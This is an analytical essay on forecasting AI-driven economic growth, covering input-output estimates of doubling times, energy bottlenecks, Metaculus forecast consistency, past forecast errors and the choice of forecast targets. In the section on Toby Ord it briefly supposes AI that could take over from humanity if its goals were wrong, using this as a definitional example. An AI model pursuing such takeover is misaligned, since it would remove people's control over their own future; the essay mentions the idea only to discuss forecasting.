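A real economy has many products that depend on each other. Suppose a factory with one machine can make one more machine a year, so it could double its equipment in a year if it needed nothing else. But each new machine takes a fifth of a unit of energy to make, and supplying one unit of energy a year takes three machines. The factory therefore needs another 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 of a machine at the power station. Making one machine a year takes 1.6 machines in total, so this economy can grow by at most 1 ÷ 1.6 = 62.5% a year. To sustain that rate, it must send three-eighths of its new machines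 to power stations.

Government input-output tables record these links for a whole economy by showing what each industry buys from every other. Economists can combine them with data on buildings, equipment and wear. For every product, they then require that

output = inputs + replacements for worn-out capital + g × the capital in use.

The maximum growth rate is the largest *g* that satisfies all these equations, and the solution also gives the mix of industries that can sustain it. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this rate.

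### Binder's estimates

The physicist Damon Binder applies this method to American data on 398 industries in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series that grew out of a project Karnofsky started. Binder assumes that AI and robots replace every worker but technology otherwise stays the same. His central case uses a $30,000 robot body, which would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock at a job worth $30 an hour.

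| Assumptions, added one at a time | Doubling time at current working hours | Doubling time with plants running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labor is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fossil fuels cost twice as much | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| New buildings take six months on average to become useful, and equipment one month | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
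| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Binder's headline result, that a fully automated economy could double roughly every year, therefore applies when people reinvest nearly everything. In such an economy, machinery would rise from 1% of output today to 17%, and construction from 5% to almost 20%.

Binder considers his figures conservative, because companies chose today's production methods when workers were expensive and capital was cheap. Per ton of steel, a 1947 mill used more workers but less equipment than a modern one, which would be an advantage once robots were cheap. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he estimates that better use of existing and historical methods could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months.

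### Payback times and the energy bottleneck

A sector's payback time is how long its capital takes to produce enough to replace itself, counting everything its suppliers use. It limits how fast the whole economy can grow. If power stations take a year and a half to generate the energy that went into building them, an economy that runs on them can't grow faster than 1 ÷ 1.5, or 67% a year, however productive its other industries are.

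Binder's payback times assume that plants run day and night and that companies no longer need offices and other capital for human workers:

| Sector | Payback time with today's technology | Payback time if everything runs on solar electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electric power | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
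| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

Energy is the tightest constraint on growth in both columns. With solar power, it limits the economy as a whole to doubling in about 1.4 years, compared with seven months on fossil fuels. But fossil fuels could not support the faster rate for long. Binder calculates that there is too little oil to build much more than one extra copy of today's capital stock, and burning coal on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

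Even if energy were free, the doubling time would fall only from seven months to about five and a half, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

Solar power's payback time is long partly because engineers design panels to last 25 years. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel that lasts one year and takes far less energy to make is a better investment. Binder designed a minimal system of such panels, with storage and transmission lines, and found that it could double within weeks. The design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet produces at scale. He warns that complicated products such as robots and chips might take longer to double.

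### Objections to annual doubling

The person who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This seems right, because the input-output method assumes full automation and so can't provide evidence that it will happen. Binder writes that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen.

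Some economists doubt that automation will ever be complete enough for explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that "weak links" will limit that growth, because output depends on the tasks that improve slowly as well as on those that machines do well. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. With annual doubling, that leaves a little over four years to automate the last task. This answer works well if workers can learn the task quickly, as they could with carrying boxes, but badly if it takes a decade to learn, as Lee suspects some chipmaking jobs do.

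Binder also understates how much the price of robots matters. By his own figures, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would raise the doubling time at current working hours from 1.2 years to 2.1, yet he writes in the same article that such an increase would not affect growth significantly.

Binder measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because prices would change too much. His annual doubling is therefore not a forecast that gross world product will double each year. Yet he argues that economists' forecasts of GDP growth are wrong by an order of magnitude if AI can fully automate the economy.

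### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Binder's calculation starts with robots already doing everything. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how the world might get there and what could follow:

1. AI directs human workers, for example through phones with cameras and microphones.
2. Robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories.
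3. Very small machines copy themselves much faster than factories can.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. Individual workers would become about twice as productive, better organisation would triple output, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double it again. If this took eight years, output would grow by an average of 33% a year, which is above the usual 30% threshold even without new robots.

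The tenfold figure is probably too high. The factor of three comes from comparing top firms with average ones, but Binder attributes much of the gap between manufacturing plants to pricing, location and measurement error, and assumes AI could close only about a third of it. In his data, the best tenth of plants produce at least 50% more than average from the same inputs, so closing a third of that gap would raise output by roughly 17%, compared with the 200% increase implied by a factor of three. Ten times the output would also require far more steel, electricity and factory space, which AI-directed workers would have to produce first.

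For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time of robots in two ways. American manufacturers produce value equal to about half their physical capital each year, which suggests a doubling time of two years, or about one if AI runs the factories better and for longer hours. Alternatively, a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 of work a year pays for itself in five months. Adjusting for the cost of building new factories quickly, and for savings on human engineers and managers, raises this to about a year. Their main text gives a doubling time "on the order of a year", but their appendix ends with "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

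They expect growth to accelerate as manufacturers gain experience, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every third doubling, the number of robots would be doubling about every six weeks after five and a quarter years. If the growth rate doubled only after every fifth doubling, reaching that pace would take almost nine years.

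Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts that such comparisons prove physical things can double that fast, but considers them weak evidence about AI, which, unlike fruit flies, needs chip factories to multiply.

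### What would it take to build a Dyson sphere?

Epoch AI's essay argues that forecasters have thought a lot about how capable AI might become, but very little about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. A claim that superhuman AI will produce nanotechnology or a Dyson sphere within a few years depends on both. The essay proposes that researchers define a specific technology concretely, specify the number of AIs, their thinking speed and the machines they control, and then estimate how long the work would take. Epoch AI could find only one public example, Binder's solar design.

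The essay shows that such estimates can work, though it gives no date for a Dyson sphere. In 1903, for example, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before one reached it. Epoch admits that it chose successful examples and that the failures might look much worse. Tsiolkovsky's calculation also showed what was possible without giving the date a forecaster needs.

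An analysis of this kind would make Christiano's odds on AI being "able to" build a Dyson sphere easier to interpret, because the analysis would have to specify the AI's starting resources.

### The cost of hurrying

Binder's model includes construction delays, but no extra charge for speed. Twice as many factories cost twice as much, however quickly people want them. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation would affect the economy, makes rapid expansion of computing progressively more expensive. If purchases in a year equal *r* times the existing stock of computing power, each unit costs

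((1 + br)^χ − 1) ÷ (χbr)

times as much as it would without any rush. Here *b* sets the size of the penalty and χ sets how steeply it rises. Epoch considers values of χ above 2, partly because a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production. With χ = 3 and *b* = 1, chosen for illustration, expanding by 30% makes each unit 33% more expensive. Expanding by 100% makes it 2.3 times as expensive, and by 300%, seven times.

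In GATE, computing hardware also loses about 30% of its capacity a year to failures and obsolescence, so doubling the stock in a year means buying new hardware equal to 130% of the existing stock. The model includes a limit on waste heat, but it is very distant. At the limit Epoch sets, the most efficient chips it thinks possible would provide enough computing power for several hundred thousand human-equivalent AIs per living person.

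So far, high costs have not stopped the expansion of AI computing. The world's stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. This shows that one industry can grow extremely fast when buyers are willing to pay, but not that the whole economy can. AI companies can outbid other industries for electricity, builders and space in chip factories, but this wouldn't work if every industry tried to triple at once.

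### Two forecasts from 2023

In the May 2023 essay that defined transformative AI by output, energy and population, Matthew Barnett asked how many workers the world's chips could replace if somebody discovered the software for AGI immediately. He estimated that the world had less than $75 billion of AI hardware, enough to buy 2.5 million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each. Together, these could perform at most about 10²² operations a second. A common estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the chips could run about ten million human-equivalent workers, compared with a world labor force of about three billion. Because a new chip factory takes around three years to build, Barnett gave only about a 1% chance to transformative AI within four years.

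The chip count is now badly out of date. By January 2026 the world had the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total will be close to 40 million by January 2027, enough for roughly 150 million workers by Barnett's method. Binder's method would give almost 700 million, because he accounts for people working only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. Both figures could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction, since nobody knows how much computing it takes to match a brain.

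Barnett's conclusion has proved more accurate than his chip count. His four-year period ends in May 2027, and there is little sign that world output will jump by 30% before then. After a reader objected that millions of AI workers could concentrate on AI research instead of spreading across the economy, Barnett raised his published probability of transformative AI before 2030 from 2% to 5%, and later to 18%. But he explained that he was mostly correcting how he had plotted his forecast, and that his underlying view had changed only a little.

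The other forecast is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders. They asked when AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and multiplied the probabilities of ten conditions. They estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier conditions had been met.

| Condition, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
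| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 per human-equivalent hour | 16% |
| Companies produce cheap, good robots at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
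| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The three physical conditions (running costs, robots, and chips and power) have a combined probability of 4.4%. If all three were certain, the overall probability would be 9%.

The 46% for chips and power and the 16% for running costs now look low. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Binder points out that AI is already far cheaper than people at routine translation, transcription and small programming jobs. These examples don't settle the running-cost condition, which concerns AI able to do nearly everything, but the cost of any given level of ability keeps falling fast.

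Raising the probability of the running-cost condition to 80% and that of the chips and power condition to 90% increases the combined probability from 0.4% to about 4%. Also raising both software conditions to 90%, which seems reasonable after the progress of the past three years, gives 13%. Robots have not had a comparable breakthrough, so 60% for that condition is still defensible.

A product of ten probabilities is very sensitive to small errors in each one. The geometric mean of these ten is about 58%. If it were 80%, the product would be 11%. It is also hard to estimate each step while assuming the earlier steps have succeeded. Once AI can learn any job faster than a person, it can help design robots and chip factories, so those later steps should be much more likely than they look from today.

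### A two-year and a ten-year build-out

Suppose two forecasters agree about when AI and robots will be *able* to do all work but disagree about the build-out, the time from then until world output first reaches 130% of its previous peak. One expects the build-out to take two years and the other ten.

| | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by | Chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and robots can do all work | 2030 | 2034 | 2045 | 64% |
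| Growth target, two-year build-out | 2032 | 2036 | 2047 | 59% |
| Growth target, ten-year build-out | 2040 | 2044 | 2055 | 25% |

Asked for the probability of explosive growth by 2040, one would answer 59% and the other 25%. They disagree only about construction, though a reader might think they disagree about AI. Binder calls a few years' delay in adopting AGI "a rounding error" next to the uncertainty about when it will arrive. That may be true of a two-year delay, but a ten-year delay would more than halve the forecast for 2040.

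Binder's own work suggests an intermediate speed. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition from today's American economy, which makes too few machines and too little metal to grow at the maximum rate. If people save half of output and new capital takes six months to become useful, energy production takes 4.3 years to double, then 2.3 years to double again. Growth averages about 17% a year during the first doubling and 35% during the second. If the rest of the world grew at the same pace, energy use would probably pass Barnett's 30% threshold five or six years after full automation.

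The five or six years begin when robots can do all the physical work. Binder thinks AI that can do every remote job could also operate a robot, so in his view the automation of remote work gives nearly the same starting date. Lee expects that making enough humanoids will take 10 to 20 years even after somebody builds a good one. A forecaster who agrees with Lee and starts counting from the automation of remote work should expect the build-out to take well over ten years.

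## Comparing forecasts that use different targets

Two people can forecast different events and still contradict each other. Someone who expects AGI in 2033 and a growth boom within four years of it, for example, can't also expect the boom to start in the 2050s. Metaculus is useful for checking this kind of consistency because it has questions about several targets and shows their medians on the same day.

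### Consistency tests on Metaculus medians

| Median forecast | July 2025 | October 2025 | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | June 2037 | May 2042 | September 2043 | May 2040 |
| World output at 130% of its previous peak | October 2050 | January 2055 | January 2055 | October 2059 |
| Years from AGI to output 25% above its previous peak | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.1 |

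Any one of three events can meet the definition in Aldred and Barnett's question on transformative AI, so the question's median should be no later than the median for any of the three. If one of the events is output reaching 130% of its previous peak, as in Barnett's 2023 essay, the question's median meets this condition on every date in the table.

The chance that at least one of several events happens also has an upper limit, which is the sum of their separate chances. The October 2025 quartiles shown with Metaculus' *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020) imply roughly a 33% chance of the output jump by May 2042 and a 28% chance of a 30% jump in energy use. These add up to 61%, so a 50% chance of transformative AI by then is possible. But most of the futures with an energy jump would then need to have no output jump, unless a population collapse makes up the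 difference. That would be strange, since output normally grows faster than energy use.

The forecasts fail a second test, which adds the forecast wait after AGI to the forecast AGI date and compares the result with the median date for the output jump. In October 2025, the AGI median was June 2033. Adding the 3.4-year wait gives late 2036, about 18 years before the median for the output jump. In February 2026, Longterm Wiki recorded an AGI median of April 2033, and the same calculation gave May 2037, 22 years before the median for the jump.

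Medians don't add exactly, though. Both forecasts have long tails towards late dates, which push the median of the total later than the sum of the medians. Adding the medians of the AGI forecast from the second half of 2026 (November 2030) and the February forecast of the wait gives the end of 2034. If the two are independent, the median of the total is about 2040.

The upper quartiles of the two forecasts give the latest median for the output jump that is consistent with both. There is a 25% chance that AGI comes after October 2036 and a 25% chance that the wait exceeds 16.4 years, so there is at least a 50% chance that neither happens. The median for the output jump should therefore be no later than early 2053. The actual median of October 2059 is later than even this limit, but by less than seven years instead of 22.

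The clearest contradiction is between two growth forecasts that can be compared directly. If output in some year is at least 130% of its previous peak, growth in that year must be at least 30%. The chance of such a jump by 2055 therefore can't exceed the chance that growth reaches 30% at some point this century. In November 2025, forecasters gave the jump a 50% chance. But on Metaculus' *What will the maximum world real GDP growth in percentage points be*, they gave only about a 25% chance that growth would exceed 30% in any year of the century. By August 2026, the upper quartile of the Metaculus forecast had fallen to 28.9%, and the median was 11.3%.

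Some forecasts seem to contradict each other only because their criteria differ. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI in September 2027 and superintelligence 28 months later, in January 2030. That is ten months before their median for general AI. These forecasts can be consistent because the general AI question requires a robot to assemble a model car, and a superintelligence might not have a suitable robot.

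### Why the medians disagree

The choice between a 25% and a 30% growth threshold explains little of the gap between the AGI and output forecasts. nostramus, who wrote the question about the wait after AGI, based it on Cotra's definition of transformative AI, which implies growth of 20–30% a year. Growth that peaked at 27% would pass only the lower threshold, but accelerating growth would soon pass both. If the growth rate doubled every three years, for example, it would rise from 25% to 30% in about nine months.

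The form of the question probably matters more. Forecasters who are asked how many years a boom will take may assume that there will be one. The October 2025 forecasts of the wait between AGI and a 25% jump in output imply a more than 75% chance that the jump will come within 15 years. Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) asks whether growth will reach 30% within 15 years, and the forecast was 58%. Combining that 58% with a 75% chance of AGI by October 2036 gives a 44% chance of the jump by late 2051, which fits a median in the 2050s. The question about the wait is therefore more likely to be the outlier.

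An average can also obscure a single year of very fast growth. The 7.4% growth that Metaculus forecasters predict for five years after AGI could be consistent with the forecast of a 25% jump within about four years, if the 7.4% is an average over the five years. One year of 25% growth and four of 3% average 7.1% a year.

The questions also draw different groups of forecasters, some of them small. About 1,900 people have forecast general AI, but by February 2026 only 66 had forecast the wait after it and 114 the output jump. In a small group, a few people can move the median by years. The median for Aldred and Barnett's transformative AI question moved more than six years later between July and November 2025, while the number of forecasters rose from 155 to 164. Later in November it had moved another five months, although nobody had joined. By February it had moved almost four years earlier,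 while the output median had moved almost four years later. Progress in AI is unlikely to explain both of these opposite shifts.

Forecasters have little reason to fix such contradictions. Metaculus has scheduled the output question to resolve in 2201. Hadshar notes that the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was unusual among published forecasts in rewarding people for long-range answers, which it did through reciprocal scoring.

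Real money might not help much either. Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet that real gross world product will* (2024) implies a 15% chance of the output jump by 2043, while the question about the jump's date implies about 34%. Suppose both were markets that paid $1. A trader could bet on a jump by 2043 in the first for 15 cents and against it in the second for 66 cents. The trader would spend 81 cents and be certain of $1 in 2043, a return of about 1.2% a year, which a savings account could beat.

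A reader who needs consistent forecasts should therefore get them from one person or one panel, instead of combining the medians of different questions. Where that isn't possible, the general AI question deserves more weight than the others, because it has far more forecasters and they update their forecasts more often.

### How forecasts for different targets have turned out

Consistent forecasts can still be wrong. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened.

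| Target | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | OpenAI published a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |
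| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| GDP and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most other forecasters, but his two clearly wrong forecasts were still much too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

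He traces his errors to two mistakes. He assumed that the faster progress since 2024 might fade, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line, which would put a rise from 2% to 4% on par with a rise from 10% to 12%. But going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds of solving a problem, so an equal improvement from 10% leads to about 20%.

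Revenue forecasts look badly wrong when the error is measured in dollars, but much better when it is measured in time. Revenue passed the superforecasters' figure at least five months early, even though OpenAI's revenue later turned out to be lower than reported. Its revised $50 billion plus Anthropic's $65 billion in September still gives $115 billion. Todd had expected a FrontierMath score of 97% in 2030, so a score of 94% in September 2026 came more than three years early. His revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

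A survey from the start of 2025 suggests that errors also depend on who is forecasting. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes 421 respondents, half of whom expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity puzzles (62% against an actual 82%), and too high for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks (88% against an actual 81%). They expected three AI companies to reach a combined $16 billion in annualized revenue, but the total was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

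According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later, so the results didn't show whose dates for advanced AI were right. People can agree about next year's scores but disagree about how much those scores mean for the automation of remote work, as Kokotajlo and Erdil do.

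The *AI 2027* scenario predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated earnings. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

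Forecasters have mostly been too low on measures close to the AI companies, such as test scores and sales, and right so far about national output and employment. The errors are therefore not limited to benchmarks, since sales are an economic measure. Being right about output is weaker evidence of skill, because forecasters only had to predict that nothing unusual would happen yet.

### Ord's case for vague targets

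Todd could find his mistakes because FrontierMath has a score. Toby Ord thinks that insisting on targets that can be scored can distract forecasters from what they want to know. He defines transformative AI as AI capable enough to cause dramatic changes to civilisation. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the rate of technological progress. He wants a date for planning, especially for judging when AI safety work has to be finished.

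A verifiable alternative is the year when AI can replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs. Ord objects that a forecaster would spend much of their effort on the last 1%, such as jobs where the law may require a person to take responsibility or clients may want a personal relationship. These details could move the forecast by years, but they have almost no bearing on whether AI could take over. The forecaster would also have to forecast how the date for remote jobs relates to the deadline for safety work.

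Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan to rope themselves together before they enter the cloud, even though they won't be able to say later exactly when they entered it.

One critic replied that people will argue for years about whether AI "could take over", just as they have about AGI, and that nobody knows how to tell permanent unemployability from ordinary unemployment. People may never agree on whether AI could have taken over if it never tries to.

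Forecasts of a vague target also can't be scored. By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected both of his mistakes, and he reports that his forecasts became more accurate. If he had only forecast when AI could take over, he would have had no results to learn from. A vague target doesn't remove the need for Ord's second forecast either. To estimate when AI could take over, a forecaster still has to judge which abilities a takeover would require and when AI will have them, but these judgments go unstated, so others can't check them.

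His point about the last 1% is good, but it is mainly an argument against thresholds near 100%. Legal signatures and personal relationships matter much less with a threshold of 90%.

### Chains of conditional questions

Forecasters can connect a target that will settle soon to one that matters more by asking a chain of conditional questions, each of which assumes that the earlier events have happened. A chain might go from a capability to deployment to an impact. In the made-up example below, two forecasters give the same overall chance of a jump in output for very different reasons.

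| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI can do 90% of remote work by 2032 | 60% | 25% |
| 2. If so, AI does at least half of all remote work by 2037 | 50% | 80% |
| 3. If both, world output jumps by 10% in some year by 2042 | 30% | 60% |
| **All three happen** | **9%** | **12%** |
| Chance of the jump if only the first happens | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of the jump if the first doesn't happen | 5% | 2% |
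| **Total chance of the jump** | **14%** | **14%** |

Multiplying the probabilities of the three links gives A only a 9% chance of a jump, which is too low because it leaves out the other ways to get one. AI might spread late but still raise output in time, which adds 0.6 × 0.5 × 10% = 3 percentage points. AI might also miss the 2032 date but catch up, or something else might cause the jump, and these two possibilities together add 0.4 × 5% = 2 percentage points.

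The chain shows that A expects capable AI soon but doubts its economic effects, while B has the opposite view. If AI can do the work by 2032, A's forecast of a jump should rise to 20% and B's to 50%. If it can't, their forecasts should fall to 5% and 2%. Observers therefore learn something about both forecasters ten years before the last question settles. However, later links often go unscored. If A is right about the odds, the third question has a 70% chance of being annulled because its conditions fail.

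The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of economists has a simpler chain, from three scenarios for AI progress to their economic effects. This allows another consistency test, because the overall forecast should roughly equal the average of the scenario forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. For 2050, the economists expect 59.2% of American adults to be in the labor force after slow progress (which they gave a 39% chance) and 55% after rapid progress (14%). Their overall forecast is 58.3%, so their forecast for moderate progress should be about 58.5%, which is consistent with the expected order because it falls between the other two.

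### What AI forecasters have yet to show

Asking people long chains of questions is expensive, but AI could answer thousands of them cheaply. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. He describes three harder kinds of question on which they have not yet shown the same skill.

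The first kind is conditional. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because it didn't fully understand them. The experts Alexander interviewed expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters. The institute is working on a better test and expects results within months.

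The second kind is causal. A conditional forecast can be accurate and still mislead someone who uses it to choose a policy. Suppose unemployment is likely to be higher in a year when companies automate a lot of office work. Automation might be the cause, or a recession might have pushed companies both to automate and to lay off staff. The institute's survey has the same limitation, since worlds with rapid AI progress probably differ from other worlds in more ways than their AI.

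AI could separate these possibilities by making a forecast for every combination of recession, automation and other conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel. At least one company does something like this, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

Nobody can rerun the real economy to check such forecasts, so the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times. This will let them measure how much less accurate AI is on causal questions than on ordinary ones in the game. Alexander sees no obvious reason for the gap to differ in the real world, although a game has fixed rules and an economy being changed by AI may not.

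The third kind is about AI progress itself, which human and AI superforecasters have underestimated every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and in September OpenAI published an AI solution to one. A 5% event should happen one time in 20, but Todd's list contains too many misses in the same direction for bad luck to be a likely explanation. Some experts, however, don't think forecasting AI progress poses a special problem.

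Forecasting how AI capabilities lead to real-world impacts involves all three kinds of question. The first step is a question about AI progress, the later steps are conditional questions, and a government that wants to change the outcome also needs answers to causal questions. A good record of forecasting elections is therefore little reason yet to trust AI to forecast the whole sequence.

### Matching the target to the decision

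People who need a forecast for a decision can choose the target based on that decision. *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) argues that the default target in discussions of AI timelines should be "when the most important decisions will get made". The post uses rough estimates from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who puts 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later.

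It applies these to someone considering a two-year master's degree that starts in 2027 and would make them 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036. Starting work immediately gives 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points of importance up to 2036. Taking the degree gives 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63, which is slightly more.

But a person may have more influence early on, when fewer people are working on the problem. If work before 2029 counts three times as much and work after 2036 counts a third as much, the shares become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. Starting immediately then scores 87 and the degree scores 60. tlevin admits that these multipliers may be totally wrong. Still, the example shows that two people with identical forecasts of AI can reasonably make different plans.

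A labor ministry most needs to know the effect on jobs, which even a perfect forecast of AGI would leave out. In the economists' forecasts for 2050, roughly ten million fewer Americans work if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. The 28 Metaculus forecasters who answered a question about American employment five years after AGI expect a much larger effect. Their median forecast is that 40% of the population will have jobs, with quartiles of 18% and 56%. Hiring may respond sooner, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* includes forecasts of the share of new staff at large technology companies who have at most a year's experience.

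An electricity company can largely ignore the AGI date too. It needs to know several years ahead how much power data centres will use in its region. An investor in AI companies has to forecast profits, which depend on competition and costs as well as what AI can do.

| Decision | Target to forecast | Part of the forecast that matters most | Misleading substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety deadlines | Automation of AI research, assuming no deliberate slowdown | The early dates, such as the 10% and 25% points, because being late could be disastrous | World output, which on Kokotajlo's argument may speed up too late |
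| Labor policy | Employment and hiring by occupation, for both slow and rapid AI progress | The difference between the scenarios, and how soon hiring would reveal which one is happening | The date when AI *can* do the work |
| Power planning | Data centres' electricity use in each region, in terawatt-hours | The high end over the next five to ten years, because power plants and lines take years to build | AI's share of world electricity, which also depends on everyone else's use |
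| Investment in AI companies | Revenue and profit, with one accounting method for every company | The whole range, including futures in which competition keeps profits low | Benchmark scores |
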